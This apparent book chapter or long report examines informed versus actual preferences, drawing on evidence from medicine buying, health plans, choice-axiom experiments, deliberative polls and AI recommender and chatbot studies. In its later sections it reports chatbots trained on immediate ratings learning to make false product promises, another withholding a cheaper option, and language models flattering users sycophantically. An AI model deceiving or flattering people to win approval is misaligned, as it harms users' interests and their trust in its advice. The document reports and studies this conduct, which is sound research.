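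Thrifty people may read labels to find cheap pills, so thrift could explain both their knowledge and their purchases. Occupation is better evidence, since few people become pharmacists because they prefer cheap medicine. Free samples at work don't seem to explain the effect of occupation either, because it was 14 points among shoppers who were not currently employed. The effect fell to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, among people who knew every ingredient and strongly agreed that store brands were just as safe. This suggests that pharmacists and doctors buy differently mainly because of what they know and believe.

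Chefs fit this explanation less well. They were 11 percentage points more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand headache remedies, though people don't learn about painkillers by cooking. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of chefs' knowledge carries over. Chefs and some pharmacists may also just be less impressed by brands.

The study was designed to detect missing information, but a pharmacist also knows which facts matter and how to use them. The researchers cite a 1983 experiment in which telling consumers that the active ingredients were similar had no discernible effect on their choices. Printing the ingredient on the box may therefore not be enough to make a shopper choose as a pharmacist would.

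To say what a mistaken shopper loses, Bronnenberg and colleagues use a simple model. Let Δp be the extra price of the brand, Δv what the shopper thinks its extra benefits are worth, and Δṽ what they are really worth to her. She buys the brand if Δv is at least Δp. If

Δv ≥ Δp > Δṽ,

she would gain Δp − Δṽ by switching to the store brand. Suppose the brand costs $4.30 more, she thinks it is worth $5 more, and it is really worth $1 more. She would be $3.30 better off with the store brand.

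Nobody can observe Δṽ directly, so the researchers infer it from the experts' choices, assuming that a brand has the same true value to experts and to other shoppers. This assumption fails if belief in a brand helps to relieve pain. If a woman's faith in Bayer makes it work better for her, and the difference is worth $5, then she already gains 70 cents by buying it, and telling her that it is ordinary aspirin would remove that gain.

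### Employees and dominated health plans

Experts can be wrong, so their choices are an imperfect standard, but some mistakes can be identified by arithmetic alone. For example, an employee can choose between two health plans that cover the same treatment. Under the first, she pays the first $1,000 of her medical bills each year, an amount called the deductible. The second has a $500 deductible but costs her $600 more in premiums. The lower deductible saves her at most $500, so choosing the second plan loses her at least $100 whether she is healthy or ill. Economists call the second plan dominated.

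Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees at an American firm whose health plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split medical costs with employees. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by a similar one with a high deductible. Most employees chose a dominated plan. The excess cost came to 24 percent of the premiums for the plans they chose, and most of them didn't switch to a better plan the next year.

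Other firms offer similar menus. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the low-deductible one at roughly half of the firms they examined, typically with expected savings of more than $500 a year.

The employees could see the prices and deductibles, but many did not understand how these combine into a year's total cost. Bhargava and colleagues concluded this after giving people hypothetical choices between plans. Neither the size and complexity of the menu nor an informed wish to avoid high deductibles explained most of the dominated choices.

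Lower-paid employees were more likely to choose dominated plans, but for some of the poorest this may not have been a mistake. Someone with no savings might sensibly pay an extra $50 a month to avoid a $1,000 bill in January that she couldn't pay. The arithmetic compares total costs over a year and ignores when she has to pay them. The hypothetical choices are evidence against a lack of savings being the main explanation, but a person answering a hypothetical question doesn't have to pay the $1,000.

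### Subjects who could correct themselves

In both of those studies, the researchers decided which choices were mistaken. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) left that decision to the people who made the choices. By their definition, people make a mistake when they break a rule of consistent choice and would not stand by doing so after understanding the rule and what it implies for their choices.

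The laboratory experiment tested six rules, or axioms, that economists use to describe rational choice. One of them, transitivity, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. Another, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A when only A and B are on offer. About 110 subjects chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

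In the first stage, subjects saw each rule explained with coloured circles and could have it determine a choice for them. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Subjects accepted the rules about 85 percent of the time. To check whether subjects were agreeing to whatever they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give this person C over A. Subjects accepted these only about 10 percent of the time. In the online appendix, they report that 60 percent of subjects accepted all six rules and 64.5 percent accepted none of the opposites.

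Subjects then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, the experimenters showed subjects each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. Subjects could change the choices, give up the rule, do some of each or leave everything as it was. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left just over a third of the conflicts unchanged.

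Because this design compares people with themselves, differences in income or training between groups can't explain the result. "Informed" meant seeing a rule and one's own choices side by side. Subjects learned nothing new about the lotteries, and their options didn't improve. They had failed to notice what their own principles implied, which is more a failure of reasoning than a lack of facts. The experiment therefore tests a small part of the sound reasoning that full-information theories require.

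The figure of 47 percent combines six rules, and the result does not seem to hold for all of them. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other four include the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer lottery A to lottery B, you should also prefer a coin toss between A and a third lottery C to a coin toss between B and C.

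Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other rules may be too demanding for people to recognise when they have broken them, even after a prompt. If so, these subjects were still uninformed. But they may have understood and not minded. An economist who assumes the first explanation whenever someone refuses to correct a choice makes the same assumption as Socrates, who put every contrary choice down to ignorance. The economist needs other evidence of misunderstanding, such as a wrong answer to a question about what the rule requires.

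Teaching subjects the rules more thoroughly also makes it harder to interpret their choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that both main ways of testing whether violations are mistakes involve some "education" or "preaching". After a lesson in transitivity, a subject may change his choices because he sees the point, or because he thinks the teacher expects it. The low acceptance of the opposite rules shows that subjects did not obey blindly, but they could probably guess which rules an economist would approve of.

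### A weekend of deliberation

Public questions have no right answer that researchers can calculate or infer from experts' choices. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to estimate what voters would think if they had a good opportunity to consider an issue. The organisers survey a representative sample, bring its members together to read briefing materials, talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

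*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a deliberative poll held in Texas in 2019. More than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. The participants and a control group who did not attend answered the same questions before and after the weekend, so the researchers could allow for the effects of the news and of answering a survey twice.

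Those who attended moved substantially away from their parties' more extreme positions. According to the organisers' results, the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from about 62 to 21 percent.

These are stated preferences, since nobody at the event had to live with a policy they approved. The information the voters lacked may have been about a policy's cost or its effects on people. Temptation and poor options are less likely to explain a survey answer about immigration law.

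Comparison with the control group cannot show whether facts caused the change. Attendees received briefing materials, but they also spent several days with people from the other party. A Republican might have changed his mind because he learned how the immigration system works, or because he had lunch with someone whose parents would have to leave. It is debatable whether the lunch gave him information. It may have helped him imagine something he had never properly imagined, which is what Sidgwick's emotional forecast was supposed to do, or it may just have made him reluctant to disappoint someone he liked. People who will give up a weekend to talk about politics may also be more open to persuasion than those who won't.

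### Whether information makes people agree

When Protarchus accepted the mixed life of pleasure and wisdom, he predicted that everyone would prefer it. If informed people converge in this way, a developer who learned what one informed person wants would know a good deal about what the others want.

Pharmacists nearly agree on which headache pills to buy. For two pills picked at random from those that average households buy, the chance that one is a national brand and the other a store brand is 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 38 percent. For pharmacists' households it is 16 percent. Even their national-brand purchases may not reflect disagreement, because the store brand is sometimes out of stock and a pharmacist's spouse may buy their own pills. In the 22 households made up of one pharmacist living alone, the national-brand share was 5 percent.

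Experts agree much less about food. Chefs bought store brands for 77 percent of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60 percent for the average shopper. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs bought a larger share of store brands than other shoppers in 148 and a smaller share in 93, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. On average, chefs were only 2 percent less likely to buy the national brand. Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that information matters less in the many categories where even experts will pay extra for a brand.

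Nearly everyone who buys a headache pill wants it for the same purpose. Buyers who believe that two pills are equally safe and relieve pain equally well will therefore choose between them on price alone. Two chefs who know everything about two brands of ketchup can still prefer different ones. The health plans are like the pills, since almost nobody wants to pay more for the same treatment.

People who agree on the rules of rational choice can still disagree about what to choose. For example, someone who prefers safe lotteries and someone who prefers risky ones can both satisfy transitivity. If they correct their inconsistent choices, each may follow their own preference more consistently, and they may then disagree more often than before.

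In the deliberative poll, Republicans moved closer to Democrats on the proposal to make immigrants return home, but they also became more divided among themselves. The chance that two randomly chosen Republicans would differ over whether to support it rose from 33 percent before the weekend to 48 percent afterwards. Democrats became less divided over bonds for newborns, and the chance that two of them would differ fell from 47 to 33 percent.

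Deliberation can also change the form that disagreement takes. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) measured how close people's policy rankings in several deliberative polls came to being single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be placed along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from his favourite. For example, if voters rank policies by how many refugees they would admit, one may want few and another many, but neither ranks the middle option last. List and colleagues found that rankings became more nearly single-peaked after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

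This agreement is modest but useful. If everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite can't lose a majority vote to any other option on the line. Without that structure, majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The voters still disagree about how many refugees to admit, and the result gives no reason to think that more facts would bring them to one number.

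So the evidence gives Protarchus some support when people share a goal and are choosing how to reach it, but much less when they want different things. He was talking about whole lives, and none of these studies compares anything nearly as large.

### From a gap in choices to a judgement about welfare

A difference between informed and uninformed choices doesn't by itself show which are better for people, so economists need a rule for deciding which to count. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose one in *Beyond Revealed Preference*.

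They start by respecting every choice, and count A as better than B for a person if he never chooses B when A is available. But people often choose differently in different circumstances, and then this test can't rank the options. For example, a woman may pick Bayer tablets before anyone tells her what they contain and CVS tablets afterwards, so her choices don't show that either is better for her.

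Bernheim and Rangel then allow an economist to discard choices shown to rest on a mistake. If there is good evidence that the woman misunderstood what was in the packets, the economist can set aside her choice of Bayer, and the remaining choices favour the CVS tablets. The evidence has to concern how she made the decision, such as what she noticed, remembered or expected, and the economist's disapproval of what she bought is not enough.

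The method supports weaker conclusions about temptation. The man who planned to wait for two apples, but then took one, may understand both options. Neither choice involves a demonstrable error, so both count and the economist can't say which option is better for him. Addiction may be different. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel argued that the sights and situations an addict associates with a drug can disrupt his brain's prediction of how much he will enjoy it. If that is true of the smoker, an economist could disregard the purchases he makes when he passes the shop, but would still have to count those he makes calmly.

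Bronnenberg and colleagues use experts' choices to estimate what other shoppers would buy if they were equally informed. They estimate that if every shopper were as informed as a pharmacist or doctor, and prices stayed the same, the profits that national headache brands make over their variable costs would halve. Consumers would gain the equivalent of 4 percent of total spending on headache remedies. For most food and drink, the effects would be below 1 percent. These estimates depend on shoppers and experts getting the same benefit from a brand, an assumption that is easier to accept for aspirin than for ketchup.

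### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to this style of reasoning in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that economists who correct people's choices tacitly picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, which distorts the agent's consistent preferences when the person makes a decision. In this picture, the economist's job is to remove the distortion and satisfy the underlying preferences. Infante and colleagues think that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent.

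A cafeteria customer may take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, though he knows what both are and what they do to his health. Even with unlimited intelligence, attention and self-control, he might still feel more like eating whatever he saw first, and no rule of logic forbids this. An economist may say that at least one of the choices must be a mistake because the position of a dish is irrelevant, but can't identify the mistake without assuming that the customer has a fixed ranking of cake and fruit which the order of the dishes has disturbed.

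This resembles the problem of Anna, who preferred a quiet life or a public one depending on which she tried first. In both cases, removing ignorance leaves more than one answer.

The best defence is that a theory of mistakes doesn't need an inner agent. Bernheim makes a reply of this kind in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021). A woman who thinks that Bayer contains a stronger drug than the CVS tablets is wrong, and we can say so without claiming that she has a complete and consistent ranking of everything in the shop. In the cafeteria, no one has shown that the customer made an error, so both his choices count and the method doesn't rank cake against fruit. Economists who call either choice a mistake go beyond what Bernheim and Rangel allow.

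This reply answers the charge of inventing hidden preferences, but it limits what economists can conclude. They can correct a false belief about a pill or an arithmetic mistake, but they can't treat every inconsistency as an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results support this limit. Their subjects had accepted the rules, saw where they had broken them, and still left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. If Bayle and colleagues are right, people regard some inconsistencies as mistakes, particularly failures of transitivity. But an economist who adjusted someone's choices to satisfy the independence axiom could not assume that the person would recognise the result as what they had wanted all along.

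## Experiments that train or test AI on different kinds of preference

Economists who correct people's choices start from decisions already made, but an AI developer can decide beforehand which of a person's preferences a system will serve. To measure how much that decision matters, researchers have built pairs of systems that serve different preferences and randomly assigned people to them.

### Two news recommenders

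Khambatta and colleagues published an early experiment in 2023. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers chose ten articles based on the size of the gap between the actual and ideal ratings. They trained some models to predict how much a person would actually want to read each of the ten, and others to predict how much that person would ideally want to. The models used only that person's reading intentions for the other 42 articles.

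In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave their reading intentions for the 42 articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. Some got the article that the models predicted they would actually most want to read, some the one they would ideally most want to read, and some a random one. The random picks did worst on every measure. The two personalised recommenders sometimes chose the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they chose differently. The "actual" recommender more often suggested a story about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" one more often suggested personal finance tips.

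Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one from the ten. Whatever they chose, everyone then read the recommended article, so the later ratings didn't come only from people who had wanted to read it. Apart from the click rate and the monthly price, the answers are on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | "Actual" recommender | "Ideal" recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
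| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

These ideal preferences are endorsed preferences, not informed ones, and the gap between them and actual preferences looks much more like the result of temptation than ignorance. People gave both answers about the same post, so missing information can't explain why the answers differed. Reading the article gave people more information, but it barely changed the difference between the recommenders, which was 0.69 points in how much better off people expected to be and 0.71 points in how much better off they felt afterwards. People who got the "actual" recommendations also enjoyed their articles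 more, so that recommender had not misjudged what they would like.

However, a reader may say that finance tips made her better off because that is the respectable answer. No one checked whether she saved any money. Even with the "ideal" recommender, the average rating for feeling better off was slightly below the middle of the scale. The monthly prices are also only what people said they would pay.

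The "actual" recommender doesn't quite represent revealed preference either. It learned to predict what people said they wanted to read from other things they said. The only real choice in the experiment was whether to read the recommended article. A commercial recommender that learns from clicks might pick articles that tempt people more than the ones they would admit to wanting.

Participants also wanted the "ideal" articles almost as much as the "actual" ones. The researchers used the training data to simulate recommendations for people whose two picks would have differed. For ideal wanting, the "ideal" pick scored 65 and the "actual" pick scored 50, a gap of 15 points. For actual wanting, the "ideal" pick scored 52 and the "actual" pick scored 57, a gap of less than 5. An app choosing from millions of videos could probably find some that are much harder to resist than the best of ten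 news articles, and its users would then give up more enjoyment by switching to an "ideal" recommender.

The researchers correctly predicted the direction of 10 of their 11 results. They had also expected people who got "actual" recommendations to be more likely to read similar articles in future, but found no difference. Among people who had turned down the recommended article and then had to read it, those given "ideal" recommendations were more likely to want similar articles. The evidence that this group differed from the others was borderline, but the result raises the possibility that reading something worthwhile makes people want more of it.

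### Feedback before and after the outcome

In the television example, the shopper wanted the same thing before and after the purchase but learned a fact in between. Liang and colleagues use two definitions to separate his expectations from what he gets.

Let s stand for the facts when the conversation ends, such as whether a television has 8K, and let z stand for the shopper's state of mind at that moment. EU(s, z) is the utility he can expect if the facts are s and he acts as someone in state z would. Then:

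- Foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the facts that the shopper thinks possible, weighted by how likely he thinks they are.
- Hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the facts that a separate model of the world treats as possible, weighted by the probabilities it gives them. This model doesn't take the conversation as input.

The shopper's state of mind affects both values because it determines what he buys, but only the foresight value also depends on what he expects to get. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value just by making him more optimistic.

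Suppose, using invented numbers, that a TV with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, a TV without it is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop has no 8K TVs. If the chatbot admits this, he buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it promises 8K, he becomes 90 percent sure of getting it and buys a TV. The foresight value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. Training on foresight therefore rewards the false promise over the honest answer, and training on hindsight does the reverse.

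The chatbot can't gain by misleading the shopper if what it tells him doesn't affect the world model's prediction, though that prediction may still be wrong about the television.

Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback improves as the evaluator sees more of what follows. If each step's reward lies within a fixed range and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then comparing two chatbots after N steps misstates the true difference in utility by at most

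γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the greatest possible utility is 10. The error is at most 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But this guarantee depends on the discounting, which gives almost no weight to a harm that appears after 60 steps, even though it may matter much more to the person who suffers it.

The chatbots were versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small language models from 2023 and 2024, and the simulated customer was the larger Llama-3.1-70B. In training with immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared two shops' chatbots as soon as the conversations ended. In training with hindsight feedback, it first made its purchases and learned whether they met its requirements. On a scale from −1 to 1, a Llama-2 chatbot trained with immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, but its customers'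 average utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18.

Training on immediate feedback also somewhat reduced performance outside shopping. In one test, which asks models to recognise made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B was right 57 percent of the time before either kind of training, 50 percent after training on immediate feedback and 58 percent after training on hindsight feedback.

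The experiment with 200 people compared two Llama-3 chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the chatbot that had learned from immediate feedback and ten used the one that had learned from hindsight:

| Measure | Learned from immediate feedback | Learned from hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
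| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. Those ratings were still some evidence of good service from the hindsight chatbot, because people who gave it higher immediate ratings also tended to have done better. The researchers found no such relationship for the other chatbot, which had learned to produce good first impressions.

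The researchers calculated "true utility" with a formula they chose, based on requirements they gave participants. It is 0 if a participant buys nothing and −1 if the item fails the requirement. If the item meets the requirement, utility is the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when an $800 TV would have met the requirement scores 0.8. A participant told to buy an 8K TV would score −1 for buying a 4K one, even if he couldn't tell the difference and was happy with it.

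The hindsight ratings came from the participants themselves, so they are better evidence that people preferred the outcome. They still concern an imaginary purchase in a study that took about five minutes.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether their simulated customers behaved like real ones. They gave each of ten training scenarios to 30 people, and the language model agreed with the majority about which shop was better in all ten. Its actions, such as buying an item or leaving, matched people's 95 percent of the time. This is reassuring for simple shopping tasks, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and agreement with the majority can hide a large minority with different preferences.

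Small models may also respond to this training differently from the much more capable ones now in use. A larger model would have the same incentive to make false promises, but the experiment can't show how often it would make them.

The researchers report a failure in which hindsight training led a chatbot to withhold information. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $770 model had them, but the chatbot mentioned only a $950 one. The customer bought it and found that it did have adjustable racks. Because the feedback covered only the item bought, the customer had no reason to rate the chatbot lower for omitting the cheaper model.

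Better feedback would have to include the alternatives, and feedback on advice about a career or medical treatment might also have to come months later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements made at the time of a conversation can mislead when consequences are delayed or when people learn something relevant only by following the advice.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Unlike a shopper who discovers a false promise when the television arrives, someone who gets flattering advice about an argument with a friend may never find out that it was bad. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They use "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement, flattery or validation from an AI system.

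They first compared replies from 11 language models with human judgements. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the poster in all of these cases, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of problematic actions that included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

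These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected an action. On 3,027 general advice questions, the median model gave only 885 replies that counted. For the Reddit posts, the researchers asked for only a verdict, so a model couldn't answer that both sides had a point. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

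Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Both versions used a release of GPT-4o from before the update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

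People who talked to the approving chatbot about their own conflicts judged themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of its replies about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the imagined disputes.

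An AI that learned from these ratings would therefore learn to flatter. But the experiment doesn't fully show that people prefer flattery to honest advice, because the other chatbot was told to find fault, even with participants who had behaved reasonably. People may have marked it down for being unfair. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The same problem affects the results about blame. In the imagined disputes there was at least a consensus that the person was wrong, but nobody knew who was at fault in the real ones.

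In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked to an AI with an objective persona, a baseline persona or one of two sycophantic personas. They rated the objective persona lower for respect than all the others, including the baseline. So people can dislike an objective AI even when the alternative isn't designed to flatter them.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic AI got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. Participants had tried all three, as Mill's competent judges must, though only briefly. Those who picked the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but they were not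 significantly more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

#### Would people still prefer it if they knew?

Cheng and colleagues report no case in which participants learned that the chatbot had been flattering them and then rated it again. In the live experiment, the researchers explained the deception only after collecting all the ratings. They did tell some readers of the imagined disputes that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and the reply had just as much influence either way. But knowing that a machine wrote some advice is different from knowing that it would have approved of almost anything the reader did.

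This leaves two explanations of the high ratings. The first is that people may have mistaken flattery for an honest opinion. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the approving chatbot as "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked to the disapproving one. If so, the ratings are like the shopper's first rating, and should fall once people learn that the chatbot was flattering them. The researchers suggest this when they compare flattery to praise from a friend who turns out to be insincere.

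Alternatively, people may enjoy the reassurance and want it even when they know it means little. The answers of the 500 people who compared three AIs provide some support for this, because those who chose the sycophantic one cited its understanding rather than better advice. If so, telling people about the flattery might change their preference little, just as a smoker who knows the risks may still want to smoke.

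An experimenter could test this by telling half the participants, after their first rating, that the chatbot had instructions to take their side. If this group's ratings then fell much further than the other half's, missing information would explain much of the preference. If they didn't, the experimenter could ask whether people wished they wanted this kind of advice. A participant might reasonably say yes, for example if they were grieving and wanted comfort.

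Even this test would not show how the advice affected the friendship. To judge that, participants would need to hear from the other person in the conflict, whose views were not included in any of these ratings.

### Paying for a better ranking

If people could recognise which system served them better, they might choose it, and a developer would have less need to idealise their preferences. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether people can do this, using lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. Schleef first measured each participant's attitude to risk by asking what guaranteed sum would be as good as an even chance of $10 or nothing. The analysis covers 284 people.

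Participants then chose repeatedly from lists of ten lotteries. One algorithm ranked lotteries by their expected utility to the participant. The other, which Schleef calls the platform algorithm, subtracted the expected cost of paying out from this utility. Suppose a cautious person is indifferent between a risky lottery that pays $6 on average and a safer one that pays $5. The platform algorithm ranks the safer one higher because it costs less. Its picks still suit her attitude to risk, but they give her less money on average.

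Each participant used both algorithms for ten rounds. The screen labelled them "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" without explaining what either did. With the platform algorithm, people chose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average. Allowing for their attitudes to risk, this was equivalent to losing $0.57 for certain. They did notice some difference between the algorithms, since they picked the top lottery 45 percent of the time with the aligned algorithm and only 21 percent with the platform algorithm.

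Schleef then gave everyone a dollar, which they could keep or spend on raising their chance of getting one of the algorithms for ten more rounds. On average, they spent $0.14 on the aligned algorithm, counting money spent on the platform algorithm as negative. But what they spent was largely unrelated to how much they had gained from the aligned algorithm. Their gains, the time they saved, the order of the algorithms and their attitudes to risk together explained about 3 percent of the variation in spending.

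The small average doesn't show that people undervalued the aligned algorithm. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting it from 50 to 100 percent. If the aligned algorithm improves the average lottery by 70 cents, the extra chance is worth only 35 cents. Schleef calculates that nobody could expect to make money by paying. A participant who understood this would have spent nothing, however much better the aligned algorithm was for her. The weak link between spending and gains is therefore also weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems. A lower price would have tested people's judgement better.

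Still, many participants paid, and they don't seem to have based the amount on what they stood to gain. Comparing algorithms is also harder in real shops than in Schleef's experiment, because products differ in many ways and customers seldom try two rankings of the same goods. Schleef concludes that giving people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them. He leaves open whether they would choose better if they were told what each algorithm was for.

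### What each design isolates

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | When people judged | What could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues | Whether the recommender served actual or ideal wants | Before and after reading | Mainly temptation |
| Liang and colleagues | Whether the chatbot learned from feedback before or after the outcome | Before and after learning the outcome | Missing information |
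| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the AI approved or disapproved | Before learning about the flattery | Missing information, temptation or a real wish for support |
| Schleef | Whether the ranking served only the participant or also the platform | After using both rankings | Missing information about the rankings |

Waiting before asking for feedback worked for the shopping chatbots because buyers learned something that changed their verdict, but waiting alone would not have been enough for the news recommenders. A developer who waited until people had read their articles and then asked how enjoyable the articles were would still have favoured the paternity scandal. To favour the finance tips, the developer had to ask whether reading the article had made people better off.

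Asking the shopper a better question before the television arrived wouldn't have helped, because he still believed the false promise of 8K. An experiment could vary both the question and the timing. Some people would say what they enjoyed and others what they ideally wanted, and half of each group would answer only after learning the outcome. Researchers could then see whether changing the question leads to the same AI as delaying it. The results might differ, as with the man who endorsed taking a useless heart supplement.

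None of these experiments tests what happens when people have only poor options. Liang and colleagues gave a score of 0 to a shopper who bought nothing, which is sensible for televisions but not for housing, because tenants need somewhere to live. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings from tenants who could afford only damp flats might learn which damp flats they regretted least and still get excellent ratings.

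## Evidence from deployed platforms and chatbots

In the experiments on shopping and news, researchers decided what people would learn and when to ask for their judgements. Nobody controls this on a social network or a public chatbot. Users bring different knowledge, act on some of what they read, and often never find out whether it was true. Companies record what users click and rate, and outside researchers can sometimes ask users what they wanted.

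### What Twitter's ranking showed people

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting a tweet, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with one that put the newest tweets first, so by the standard of revealed preference, they preferred it.

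In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person they collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. They also judged each tweet's emotions and, if it was political, its slant and its hostility to the other side.

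The newest-first feed is a useful comparison because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The differences below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the newest-first feed:

| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
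| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users therefore liked Twitter's selection only slightly better overall, and they liked its political tweets less. If the answers "yes", "indifferent" and "no" are scored as 1, 0 and −1, the standard deviation can't be more than 1, so the overall gain is at most 0.06 points. That is the same as six tweets in a hundred moving up one step, for instance from "indifferent" to "yes". The loss on political tweets is at most 18 in a hundred moving down one step.

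What held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted. As with the news recommenders, temptation explains this difference better than missing information does, though some people may just have given the respectable answer.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They had probably also followed some accounts because Twitter's ranking had shown them, so the newest-first feed doesn't purely reflect their own choices. Feeling worse about the other side just after reading a tweet may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram which found that ranking did not significantly affect hostility between political groups over up to three months.

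### When a reply is not a vote for more

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests one way that engagement can mislead a ranking system. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these with the values that users said they held. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings of the values are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

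The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. It was −0.15 for the values that X's ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

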